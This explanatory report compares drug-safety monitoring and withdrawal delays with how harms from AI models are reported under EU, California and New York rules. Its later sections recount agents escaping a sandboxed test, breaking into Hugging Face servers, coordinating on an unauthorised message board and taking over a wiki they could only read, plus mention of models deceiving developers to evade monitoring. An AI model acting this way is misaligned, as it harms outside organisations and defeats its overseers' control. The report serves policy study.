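The most serious outcomes are rare. *Investigation assessing the publicly available evidence supporting postmarketing withdrawals, revocations and suspensions* (Lane, Lynn and Shakir, 2018) found 18 products that lost their approval for safety reasons in at least one EU country between July 2012 and December 2016. In some cases, only certain strengths or uses of a drug lost approval and the rest stayed on sale. For example, the nausea medicine domperidone lost approval in doses above 10 mg.

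The median review took 204.5 days, and the middle half took between 143 and 535. The quickest took 93 days and ended sales of a cholesterol drug that combined nicotinic acid and laropiprant. The slowest, which began a year before PRAC existed, took 756 days and led to the suspension of ketoconazole, an antifungal that can damage the liver. Reviews seemed to get slightly shorter over the period, but the trend could easily be chance (P = 0.87). There are no published figures for the years before 2012, so we can't tell whether the reform made reviews faster.

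Case reports were part of the evidence for 17 of the 18 actions, or 94.4%, but they were the only evidence for just one, a codeine cough medicine in Germany. Lane and colleagues counted studies that the regulators cited together with others they found in journals, some published up to a year after the decision. The regulators' own citations are more telling:

| Type of evidence | Found anywhere | Cited by the regulator |
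|---|---|---|
| Case reports | 17 | 16 |
| Randomised trials | 13 | 12 |
| Systematic reviews or meta-analyses | 13 | 9 |
| Animal studies | 13 | 7 |
| Cohort studies | 10 | 3 |

Regulators seem to have combined individual cases with trials and made little use of cohort studies, which follow large groups of ordinary patients. This is surprising, since cohort studies can measure how often a harm occurs in everyday practice. The kind of harm may partly explain it. Five of the actions concerned deaths, and in four of those the cause was misuse, overdose or a medication error, where a few well-described cases can be convincing.

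The products had been on sale for a median of 36.5 years, and one of them, a form of methadone, dated from 1930. Almost all of that time passed before the formal review began, so even a much faster committee would have shortened patients' exposure only slightly.

### Semaglutide and NAION

PRAC's review of semaglutide and NAION, the optic nerve damage described at the start, ended in a change to the product information, which is the more usual outcome. The review began in January 2025, a month after two studies suggested a link.

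PRAC handled the question as a follow-up to the company's periodic safety report, not as a referral. It looked at laboratory work, trials, spontaneous reports and several large population studies. By the end of May the Danish Medicines Agency had 28 reports, 15 from people on Wegovy and 13 from people on Ozempic.

In June 2025 PRAC concluded that semaglutide roughly doubles the risk of the eye condition NAION in adults with type 2 diabetes, adding about one extra case for every 10,000 people treated for a year, according to EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025). Placebo-controlled trials also pointed to a slightly higher risk. PRAC recommended to the CHMP that the product information list NAION and advise patients to stop the drug if a doctor confirms the condition. EMA's first announcement also mentioned a legally binding Commission decision, but the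 agency deleted that reference a week later.

The review took about five months, the same as the median over six years, and came about a year after the first Danish reports. That is quick for such a rare harm, though Denmark's national health registers helped, as did the fact that millions of people were taking the drug.

The estimate of one extra case is uncertain. A doubling adds one case per 10,000 person-years only if the background rate is also about one. The FDA's later study of health records found a rate of nearly three among people with diabetes on other drugs, and doubling that would add about three cases. But the relative increase in that study was well short of a doubling.

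The label lists NAION as "very rare", meaning that it affects up to 1 in 10,000 users. This may also mislead patients, because it leaves out how long they take the drug, and many people take semaglutide for years. If PRAC's estimate is right and the extra risk stays constant, about 1 in 2,000 people who take it for five years would develop NAION because of the drug.

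## How long the delays are, what causes them, and what false alarms cost

Withdrawing a drug has usually taken much longer than the year or so that European regulators needed to add a warning about semaglutide. Onakpoya and colleagues studied 462 withdrawn products and found a median delay of six years between the first published report of the adverse reaction and withdrawal. Only some of that delay was avoidable, because early evidence is often weak and acting on a mistaken suspicion also harms patients.

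### What the reviews of withdrawn drugs found

The same review measured how long it took for someone to report the harm in the first place. These are the medians in years, with the range of the middle half in brackets:

| Interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

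The more recently a drug was launched, the sooner somebody published a report of its harm. But the time from report to withdrawal showed no consistent trend among drugs launched after 1960, and it was no shorter for drugs whose harm was reported early.

In the review, however, over 80% of withdrawals from 1985 onwards came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half for the whole list. The researchers took this as a sign of improvement, but the list is biased towards short delays for recent drugs, because it ends in 2013 and includes only drugs withdrawn by then. Suppose delays are always spread evenly between 0 and 20 years, so the true median is ten. A drug whose harm doctors first reported in 2003 is on the list only if its delay was ten years or less. The median delay for such drugs on the list is therefore five years, even though delays have not shortened.

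The same team found shorter delays in two smaller reviews. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) covered 95 drugs withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death and 12 more within two years. The other 38 (47%) took longer, so the median delay was a little under two years.

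For 40 drugs withdrawn in every country that sold them, the median time from first report to worldwide withdrawal was one year (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016, *Worldwide withdrawal of medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*), but a quarter took about six years or more.

The reviews report different delays mainly because they cover different drugs and measure from different events. The list of 462 includes some very old remedies, which doctors had used for decades before anyone systematically collected reports of harm. The review of deaths measures from the first death, which gets more attention than a milder reaction and may come years after one. Nearly all the worldwide withdrawals date from 1980 or later, and manufacturers initiated 28 of the 40. A company that withdraws a drug everywhere has usually seen evidence it can't easily dispute, or expects lawsuits, so quick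 decisions were most likely in these cases. The one-year median is therefore a poor guide to the delay for drugs whose makers fought to keep them on sale.

### When the clock should start and stop

The researchers dated the first report by starting from the reaction that led to a drug's withdrawal and searching the medical literature for the earliest publication that mentioned it. Nobody could have done this at the time, because a doctor who read a letter about one patient in 1970 could not have known that it was the first of many. Journals also printed letters about drugs that later proved harmless, and the reviews leave those drugs out unless they too were withdrawn.

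The longest delay among the worldwide withdrawals was 43 years, for aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding in heart surgery, and it shows how much the length of a delay depends on the starting point. The review counted from the first report of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. But sales stopped in 2007 because of deaths among surgical patients, less than two years after the first large study to suggest serious harm of that kind.

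Judging regulators requires measuring the delay from when the evidence became strong enough to justify a restriction. That date depends on the threshold described earlier. None of the three reviews measured this delay. Measuring it would require reconstructing what was known about each drug year by year, as researchers did for rofecoxib with cumulative meta-analysis.

Treating the first withdrawal as the end of the delay also causes problems. Patients may have had a warning long before it, and the review of deaths has no data on such earlier steps. Withdrawal is also uncommon. In *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*, about a third of the alerts led to a restriction, and the article puts the share of drugs withdrawn after an alert at 5% to 7%. When a drug is withdrawn in one country, patients in other countries may get no protection. Metamizole, a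 painkiller, had its first recorded death in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and India banned it only in 2013.

### Following drugs and signals forward

Some newer studies avoid hindsight by starting with all the drugs or all the signals from a period and tracking what happens to them. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, February 2026) followed 560 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2019 for a median of 12 years. The FDA took safety action on 130 of them (23%). The study counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings and public safety communications as safety actions.

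The study also tested whether the 2007 Act made the agency faster. Within five years of approval, the FDA had acted on 20.7% of the drugs approved before the Act took effect and 14.4% of those approved afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance (rate ratio 0.69, interval 0.47 to 1.02). For the drugs it acted on within those five years, the median time to the first action fell from 3.1 years to 1.8 years.

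Much of this apparent gain in speed comes from a drop in later actions. By a rough calculation from the published quartiles, the FDA acted on 5% of the older drugs and 7% of the newer ones within about two years of approval. In the next three years, it acted on about another 16% of the older drugs and 7% of the newer ones. The Act may have brought some warnings forward, the newer drugs may have been safer, or the agency may have missed more problems. The study also measures time from approval, so it can't separate slow discovery from slow response.

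*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022), by Meera Dhodapkar of Yale and colleagues, comes closer to measuring the response. It followed 603 potential signals that the FDA had identified from spontaneous reports and made public between 2008 and 2019. HealthDay News (2022) reported that the agency had resolved 68.5% of them by December 2021, and that 78% of the resolved signals had led to regulatory action.

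About 190 signals were therefore still open roughly two years or more after the FDA had listed them. The share leading to action will be between 53% and 85%, depending on how those end. About 90 signals had already ended without action. A study that starts from withdrawn drugs leaves out such cases, so it makes early suspicions look more reliable than they are.

### Slow data

Delays often begin because nobody investigates a suspected reaction. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a 2006 follow-up of 63 suspected reactions that doctors had described in five medical journals in 1997. By then, nobody had examined 52 of them in any detail, and controlled studies supported only three.

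Slow reporting contributes less to the delay. *Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* estimated how much sooner statistical signals would have appeared if every report had reached the FDA within 15 days of the reaction. For muscle breakdown with the statin rosuvastatin, the signal would have appeared within about a month of the American launch instead of after five to seven months. That reaction was already on the label. For three other drugs whose serious harms were not on the label at launch, the FDA issued its first advisory 20 to 30 months after release, so faster reporting alone would probably have removed only a small part of the delay.

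A harm may also stay hidden until somebody runs a trial in the right patients. Epoetin, an anaemia drug, had been approved for 13 years when a trial linked it to deaths and tumour growth in women with breast cancer, according to *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers*. Harms take longer to detect when few people use a drug. Doernberg and colleagues found that drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as other drugs to reach their first safety action, although the interval around that estimate is very wide (2.4 to 28 times).

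Regulators tend to leave a drug on sale while they wait for a study's results, as both agencies did with rosiglitazone during the RECORD trial. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that when there are deaths, a regulator could instead suspend the drug while it gathers information. They also suggest using a looser statistical standard, such as a 90% confidence interval, to decide whether deaths in a trial need investigation. These changes would shorten delays but produce more false alarms, and temporary suspensions can harm patients who depend on the drug.

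### Undisclosed data

Sometimes the data exist but outsiders can't see them. Dithiazanine iodide, a treatment for intestinal worms, had caused eight known deaths by the mid-1960s. Two were in the medical literature, and the other six appeared in a drug company's brochure. Merck's unpublished trials of rofecoxib and Servier's decades of concealment about benfluorex are larger examples.

A company can also obscure why a drug left the market. When European regulators withdrew the antidepressant nefazodone because it damaged the liver, the manufacturer said it had stopped sales for commercial reasons. A doctor in another country who heard only the company's explanation would have had no reason to worry about patients still taking the drug.

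These cases are well documented, but they do not show how common concealment is. Most came to light because of a lawsuit, a prosecution or an unusually persistent researcher, so there may be others that nobody has found. Publication does not guarantee action either. The FDA had the complete VIGOR heart-attack figures for rofecoxib in 2000 but did not change the label until 2002.

### Rival explanations

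People have a reason to delay withdrawing a drug when they can plausibly blame something else for the harm, such as the supposed protective effect of naproxen in the case of rofecoxib, or the patient's own overdose in the case of many sedatives and painkillers. In the review of deaths, drugs that killed through overdose stayed on sale for an average of 13 years after the first reported death, compared with four years for drugs that killed at normal doses. Only 12 of the 95 drugs were in the overdose group, so a single drug can shift its average considerably. The longest delay in the review was for phenobarbital, a sedative, which was withdrawn in Sweden in 1985, 56 years after a fatal poisoning was reported in 1929.

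Most of these delays came from disagreement over whether a drug that is dangerous when misused should stay available to people who use it properly. Better evidence would not have shortened them, because nobody doubted that an overdose of a sedative could kill.

Experts disagreed about how often metamizole causes a dangerous loss of white blood cells, and some studies suggested that this was much more common in some countries than in others. If so, countries could make different decisions about the drug and all be right. But a regulator who wants to keep the drug can also use the uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

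### Commercial interest

A manufacturer loses sales if it admits that its drug causes harm, and this can affect the research it sponsors. *A Tale as Old as Time* reports that by the end of 1998, three major studies without industry funding had found a higher risk of blood clots with newer contraceptive pills than with older ones, while three studies sponsored by the pills' makers had not. If funding made no difference, the three negative results would all come from the sponsored studies only one time in 20. This suggests that funding mattered, but six studies are very few, and they may have differed in other ways.

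Commercial interest sometimes favours withdrawal. Manufacturers initiated most of the worldwide withdrawals, and the threat of lawsuits gave some of them a financial reason to do so. A company also loses little revenue by withdrawing a drug that earns little, whether or not the drug is dangerous. The commercial incentive to delay therefore mainly prolongs the sale of profitable drugs. Onakpoya and colleagues expect market share and profitability to influence a company's attitude to withdrawal, but they did not test this by comparing the delays of drugs with high and low sales.

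### Regulators reviewing their own approvals

An agency that withdraws a drug may have to admit that it should not have approved it, or should have acted sooner. Some American researchers have therefore argued for an independent group to assess safety data after approval. Others would rather strengthen the FDA's own monitoring, because an outside group would have to rebuild the expertise of the people who know the drug best.

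The evidence that agencies protect their own decisions is weak. At the FDA, the office that approves drugs wanted to keep rosiglitazone on the market and the office that monitors them wanted to withdraw it, as we would expect if the first office were defending its decision. But their different jobs could also explain the disagreement, since staff who approve drugs deal mostly with patients' need for treatment, while staff who monitor them deal mostly with injuries.

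"Breakthrough" drugs, which the FDA helps speed through development because they look especially promising, reached their first safety action in about a tenth of the time that other drugs took (time ratio 0.10, interval 0.03 to 0.32). This doesn't fit the theory well, because an agency that protected the drugs it favoured should have been slower to act on them. But it is weak evidence that the agency is impartial, since these drugs may have had more undiscovered problems when they went on sale.

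### Patients without alternatives

Regulators have a better reason to wait if patients would have nothing else to take. This may be part of why drugs for rare diseases go so long without a safety action.

In poorer countries the alternative may exist but cost too much. Onakpoya and colleagues cite a link between a country's income per person and its ability to restrict dangerous drugs. The larger review found 309 products withdrawn somewhere in Europe but only 63 somewhere in Africa. Weak regulators explain some of the gap. The review cites a World Health Organization finding that 39% of African nations lacked adequate regulatory capacity. Some of the drugs may also never have been sold in Africa, but the researchers did not have that information.

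Several causes usually operate together, so nobody can say how many years each one adds. Rofecoxib had at least four: too few heart attacks in the early trials, unpublished data, the rival explanation that naproxen protected the heart, and a manufacturer with a lot to lose. The evidence that slow accumulation of data delays withdrawal is the most general, because it comes from whole groups of drugs. The evidence for concealment and rival explanations comes mostly from the histories of individual drugs, and there is hardly any evidence that regulators' attachment to their own approvals causes delay.

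### The fear of starting a scare

Regulators may also keep quiet because they expect the public to overreact. In 1965 Isabel Gal, who was studying spina bifida in Surrey, suspected that hormone tablets used as pregnancy tests could harm the fetus. William Inman, a doctor working for Britain's drug-safety committee, doubted Gal's methods but agreed privately that the tablets were "not essential", because other pregnancy tests were available.

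Under the reasoning about thresholds, there was a strong case for restricting the tablets even on weak evidence. But they contained hormones similar to those in the contraceptive pill. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* reports that Inman feared publicity would frighten women into stopping the pill, and later recalled being advised not to discuss the matter. Inman's silence is hard to defend, since the committee could have advised against using the tablets and explained how they differed from the pill. The fear was reasonable, though, given what happened in Britain 30 years later.

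### Bendectin

Bendectin treated nausea in pregnancy, and at its peak up to a quarter of pregnant women in the United States took it. From the late 1960s, doctors wrote to medical journals about babies with birth defects whose mothers had taken it. These letters were alarming after thalidomide, but they were also inevitable because so many women took the drug. The country had about 3.6 million births in 1980, and roughly 3% of all babies have a major malformation. If a quarter of the mothers took Bendectin, about 27,000 of their babies a year would have had a major malformation even if the drug was harmless.

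The FDA investigated, and in September 1980 its advisers reviewed 13 epidemiological studies. Eleven found no link with birth defects, and two suggested a weak link with heart defects and cleft palate. The advisers agreed unanimously that the data as a whole showed no association, but recommended limiting the drug to women whose nausea had not improved with simpler measures.

The lawsuits continued anyway, and by 1983 more than 300 were pending. The manufacturer, Merrell Dow, was paying $10 million a year for insurance, while its total income from Bendectin was $13 million. It withdrew the drug that year, citing financial reasons, according to *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy* (Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues, 2014).

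Later evidence supported the FDA's advisers. *Bendectin and birth defects*, by McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues, pooled 27 studies. Slaughter and colleagues report that this analysis and an earlier one both concluded that the drug does not cause birth defects. The national rate of birth defects was the same in 1985–87, after the withdrawal, as in 1978–80. If Bendectin had doubled the risk for a quarter of pregnancies, the rate should have fallen by a fifth. If it had raised the risk in those pregnancies by only 10%, the rate would have fallen by about 2%, too little to notice, so the evidence against a small effect comes from the pooled studies.

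Meanwhile, hospital admissions for nausea and vomiting in pregnancy rose from 7 per 1,000 live births in 1974–80 to 15 or 16 in 1981–87. At about 3.7 million births a year, that is roughly 30,000 extra admissions annually. The withdrawal can't be the whole explanation, because the higher figures begin two years before it. *Bendectin and birth defects. II* (Kutcher, Engle and colleagues, 2003) compared admissions with sales and found that admissions doubled as use of the drug ended between 1980 and 1984. This fits with women giving up the drug out of fear while it was still on sale, but a comparison of national trends can't rule out other causes, such as a change in when doctors sent women to hospital. Some women may also have had abortions because they thought they had harmed the fetus, but the only evidence for this is anecdotal.

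For 30 years, American women had no approved drug for the condition. The FDA then approved the same combination of ingredients as Diclegis, after a placebo-controlled trial and a review of the earlier safety data. Slaughter and colleagues, who worked for the FDA, present the history as a warning against decisions that ignore science, but no regulator made this mistake. The FDA had cleared Bendectin and its maker still could not afford to sell it, so a higher standard of proof at the agency would not have kept the drug on the market.

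### The 1995 pill warning

On 19 October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contain the hormones gestodene or desogestrel, carried twice as high a risk of blood clots in the veins as older pills. Doctors had been reporting clots in women on the pill since 1961, so only the difference in risk between pills was new.

*Social consequences. The 'pill scare'* (Mansour and Szarewski, 1999) says that the committee issued the warning before the studies behind it were published, and that many doctors heard about it from the news before the committee's letter reached them. The Independent reported that a study in the official journal *Population Trends* suggested that one in 20 women on the pill may have stopped taking it. The abortion rate rose from 14.5 per 1,000 women in October 1995 to 16 in June 1996.

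Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health Information and Health Outcomes*, estimated how much of the rise in pregnancies was due to the warning. They compared the months before and after October 1995 with the same months of the previous year, which allows for the seasons. In the five months after the warning:

| Outcome | Increase (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All conceptions | 7.4% (4.2% to 10.7%) |
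| Conceptions ending in abortion | 9.5% (4.2% to 15.1%) |
| Conceptions ending in birth | 6.9% (3.9% to 10.0%) |

England and Wales had about 650,000 births and 155,000 abortions a year at the time, so these percentages mean very roughly 18,000 extra births and 6,000 extra abortions. There was no similar jump after October 1996 or October 1997, which makes it more likely that the warning caused this one. The effect was largest among young women, with abortions up by almost 13% among those under 20. Births also rose more in the poorest areas (8.3%) than elsewhere (5% to 6%).

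*Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths*, a French study, reports that studies since 1995 have shown a higher risk of clots with third-generation pills than with older ones containing levonorgestrel. Del Bono and colleagues write that later evidence disproved the link, which is wrong, or at least badly out of date. The warning was therefore correct, but it still caused harm.

The extra risk was small for any one woman. If 15 in 100,000 women on an older pill have a clot each year, and the newer pills double that risk, moving a million women from the newer pills to the older ones would prevent about 150 clots a year. This was worth doing because the older pills prevent pregnancy just as well. The extra pregnancies came from women who stopped without changing to another reliable method. A family doctor who already had the committee's letter could have told a worried patient to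 keep taking her pills until she could switch to an older brand, and she would have avoided both the extra clot risk and an unplanned pregnancy.

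## How harms from released AI models are reported

Drug regulators have collected reports of suspected harm since the 1960s, but laws that require AI companies to report harm are new. The EU's AI Act has required reports on the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in January 2027. Harms that these laws don't cover become known mostly through journalists and volunteers.

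An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused, contributed to or nearly caused harm. That is a working definition, because there was no agreed one by July 2025, according to Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Each channel sets its own limits:

| Channel | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who sees the report | What the recipient can do |
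|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | The model's provider | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or infrastructure; serious security breaches | 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Demand documents, test models, fine |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The system's provider | Serious harm of the same kinds | 2 to 15 days | National authorities, sometimes the AI Office | Investigate, order corrections |
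| California | Developers of the largest models; the public may also report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Pass it to other agencies, publish yearly summaries |
| New York (from January 2027) | Large developers | Broadly as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Assess developers |
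| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Alleged harm or near harm | None | Everyone, once editors accept it | Publish |
| OECD monitor | Nobody; software collects news stories | Harm covered by the press | None | Everyone | Publish |

### The two European duties

Article 55 of the AI Act, which is already in force, covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission accepts as a way of complying with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.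 For a death, the company has to report as soon as it reasonably suspects that the model played a part.

In its first report, the company can leave out what it doesn't know yet. It then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report has to analyse the cause and mention any related near misses.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and was due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed the obligations for these systems in July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Most now start on 2 December 2027, but those for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The postponed duties include incident reporting, according to Pinsent Masons. Many governments were not ready to receive reports anyway. In June 2026,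 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the required authorities, according to Forkast.

According to DLA Piper (2025), the definition of a serious incident under Article 73 includes serious harm to one person's health, but companies have complained that several of its terms are vague. Providers will normally report to the authority of the country where the incident happened. A company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model will report to the AI Office instead.

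On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the unit responsible had only 36 people that summer, according to The Next Web. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes an online tool that members of the public can use to complain about suspected breaches of the AI Act. The tool is less useful than a Yellow Card for a suspected drug reaction, because someone harmed by a chatbot may not know whether the company broke the law.

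### California and New York

California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They have to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises, meaning that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
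- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

These thresholds are much higher than those for drugs, where one patient's hospital stay is enough. If a chatbot's bad advice puts one person in hospital, none of the four categories clearly applies. But the law also covers unreleased models, which the European rules may not.

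The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report. The Office of Emergency Services can't order a company to withdraw a model. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the office's first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027, so outsiders have had little chance to learn how well the system works.

New York's law gives companies less time, 72 hours after they determine that an incident has occurred.

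### What the voluntary collections miss

The best-known collections of incident reports are the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the AI Vulnerability Database. Anyone can report an alleged incident to them, and editors decide what to publish. In 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, started a monitor that uses software to search the web for news stories about AI incidents and classify them.

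Hazell and Shakir estimated what share of drug reactions goes unreported, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI incidents. The share is probably large. A collection based on news stories can include only what journalists hear about, and they are more likely to run a story about a famous company than one about a small firm's billing software. Wei and Heim note that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, not from companies or governments, which often have the best information.

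Wei and Heim report that the databases often lack the information engineers would need to prevent a repeat. For example, a news story may say that "a chatbot" gave dangerous advice, without including the model's version, the user's earlier messages or the instructions from the business running the chatbot. If the developer has since updated the model, nobody outside the company may be able to reproduce the failure.

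Duplicates are easier to handle because the AI Incident Database groups articles about the same event under one incident. They can even be useful. Wei and Heim describe a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the American aviation regulator. Air traffic staff submitted 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that had already come from other sources. AI reporting may never become that complete, because most AI harms are harder to recognise than a bird strike, but the study shows the value of asking several groups about the same events.

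### Proposals modelled on drug safety

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues drew on American reporting systems for medicines, transport and cybersecurity to design one for AI. The main developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and malicious behaviour that emerges in a model. Users and businesses could voluntarily report anything less serious.

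The list is short partly because, if the law told companies to report every harmful answer, officials would receive huge numbers of trivial reports and might overlook the important ones. The American government's AI safety institute had a budget of only $10 million in 2024. Gailmard and colleagues would start with a narrow definition and widen it as the agency gained experience, with regular reviews to keep up with the technology.

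The other reason is that reporting an incident may expose a company to lawsuits, bad publicity and closer scrutiny, which a competitor that stays silent avoids. The proposal would therefore protect companies from penalties if they reported promptly and openly, unless they had been wilfully negligent. Companies could also get something in return, such as data on incidents across the industry. American aviation already has a similar scheme, in which pilots report their own mistakes to NASA and receive some protection from the aviation regulator's penalties.

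Wei and Heim doubt that one reporting system can be used both to learn from harms and to punish them, because people report less openly to an agency that may fine them. They suggest that AI may need a separate system for each. In the EU, the AI Office both receives the reports and imposes the fines, although the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

A narrow list of severe events will also work much better for a distinctive harm with a clear victim, such as a break-in, than for a common harm that a model makes slightly more common. Reports of individual heart attacks, similarly, could not show that a painkiller was raising the risk. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, around 9,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Reports of some of these deaths could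 not show whether the total was higher than expected. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that incident reports are hard to interpret without figures on how much people use a model and for what.

Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) discuss which concepts from pharmacovigilance could be adapted to monitor AI in healthcare, and suggest that these concepts may also be useful outside medicine. Medical AI is probably the easiest place to start, because hospitals already keep the necessary records. If software helps to read 50,000 chest scans and doctors later find 60 cancers that it missed, the hospital can calculate a miss rate and compare it with the rate for scans that doctors read alone. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot seldom finds out what happened to a user after a conversation ended. The developer of an open-weight model, which people can run on their own computers, may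 not even know that the conversation took place.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, with some safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. They found a way out and went looking for the test's answers on Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The dates up to 21 July come from OpenAI's technical report:

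| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a software flaw, and around this time an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over a server, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
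| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its models were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |
| October | News of the AI Office's requests for information |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations may be close |

Once OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings, they established the cause in only a day. Login details that OpenAI found among its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face knew an intruder had taken. Investigators of a suspected drug reaction almost never get evidence this direct.

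OpenAI was much slower to act on its earlier warnings. Its staff had noticed agents escaping eight weeks before they linked them to the Hugging Face breach, and the company later acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Its first public statement (OpenAI, 2026) did not mention the warnings of May and June. They appeared in the technical report 36 days later, along with the finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The most useful information came late, which supports the code's requirement for follow-up reports.

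*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that three outside investigators, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to work together. But the investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which excluded the earlier missed warnings. OpenAI had chosen that period, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, in a work of the same title.

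### The Commission's response

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) report in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI also told the AI Office about the break-in. If the code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach ran from 20 July, the report was due by 25 July. OpenAI's account of its initial response doesn't mention any regulator, so it doesn't show whether the company met that deadline.

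The Commission was also looking into a similar case at Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests to AI companies covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

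The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Commission's case is probably stronger because the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it had no duty to report to the AI Office.

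A second OpenAI incident became public in September. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), thousands of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki in May and posted about 18,000 messages there, although they had permission only to read it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the Commission confirmed it had received an incident report but would not say when. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported on time without knowing that date and the date when the company found out. They could also reasonably disagree about whether taking over a dormant wiki counts as a serious incident.

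The Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission had asked for more detail on the break-ins, including whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January, about half a year after the agents broke into Hugging Face.

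## What the drug cases suggest for monitoring and restricting AI models

In July 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), proposed that the government monitor open-weight models much as regulators monitor drugs. Anyone can download and run such models. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence to justify restricting them, and too little to rule out restrictions later. It recommended three steps:

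1. **Collect evidence.** The government would encourage or require audits and disclosures, support research, and keep a list of risks with indicators and thresholds for each.
2. **Evaluate it.** Officials would measure how long open models take to match the abilities of leading closed ones, and the government would keep enough experts on staff to judge the results.
3. **Act if warranted.** The government could restrict access to models or reduce the risk in other ways.

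NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compares this plan with restricting open weights and with accepting and promoting openness. NTIA acknowledged that evidence of danger might appear only after a model's release. A regulator can still withdraw a drug at that point, but nobody can retrieve model weights that people have already copied.

### What governments can restrict in late 2026

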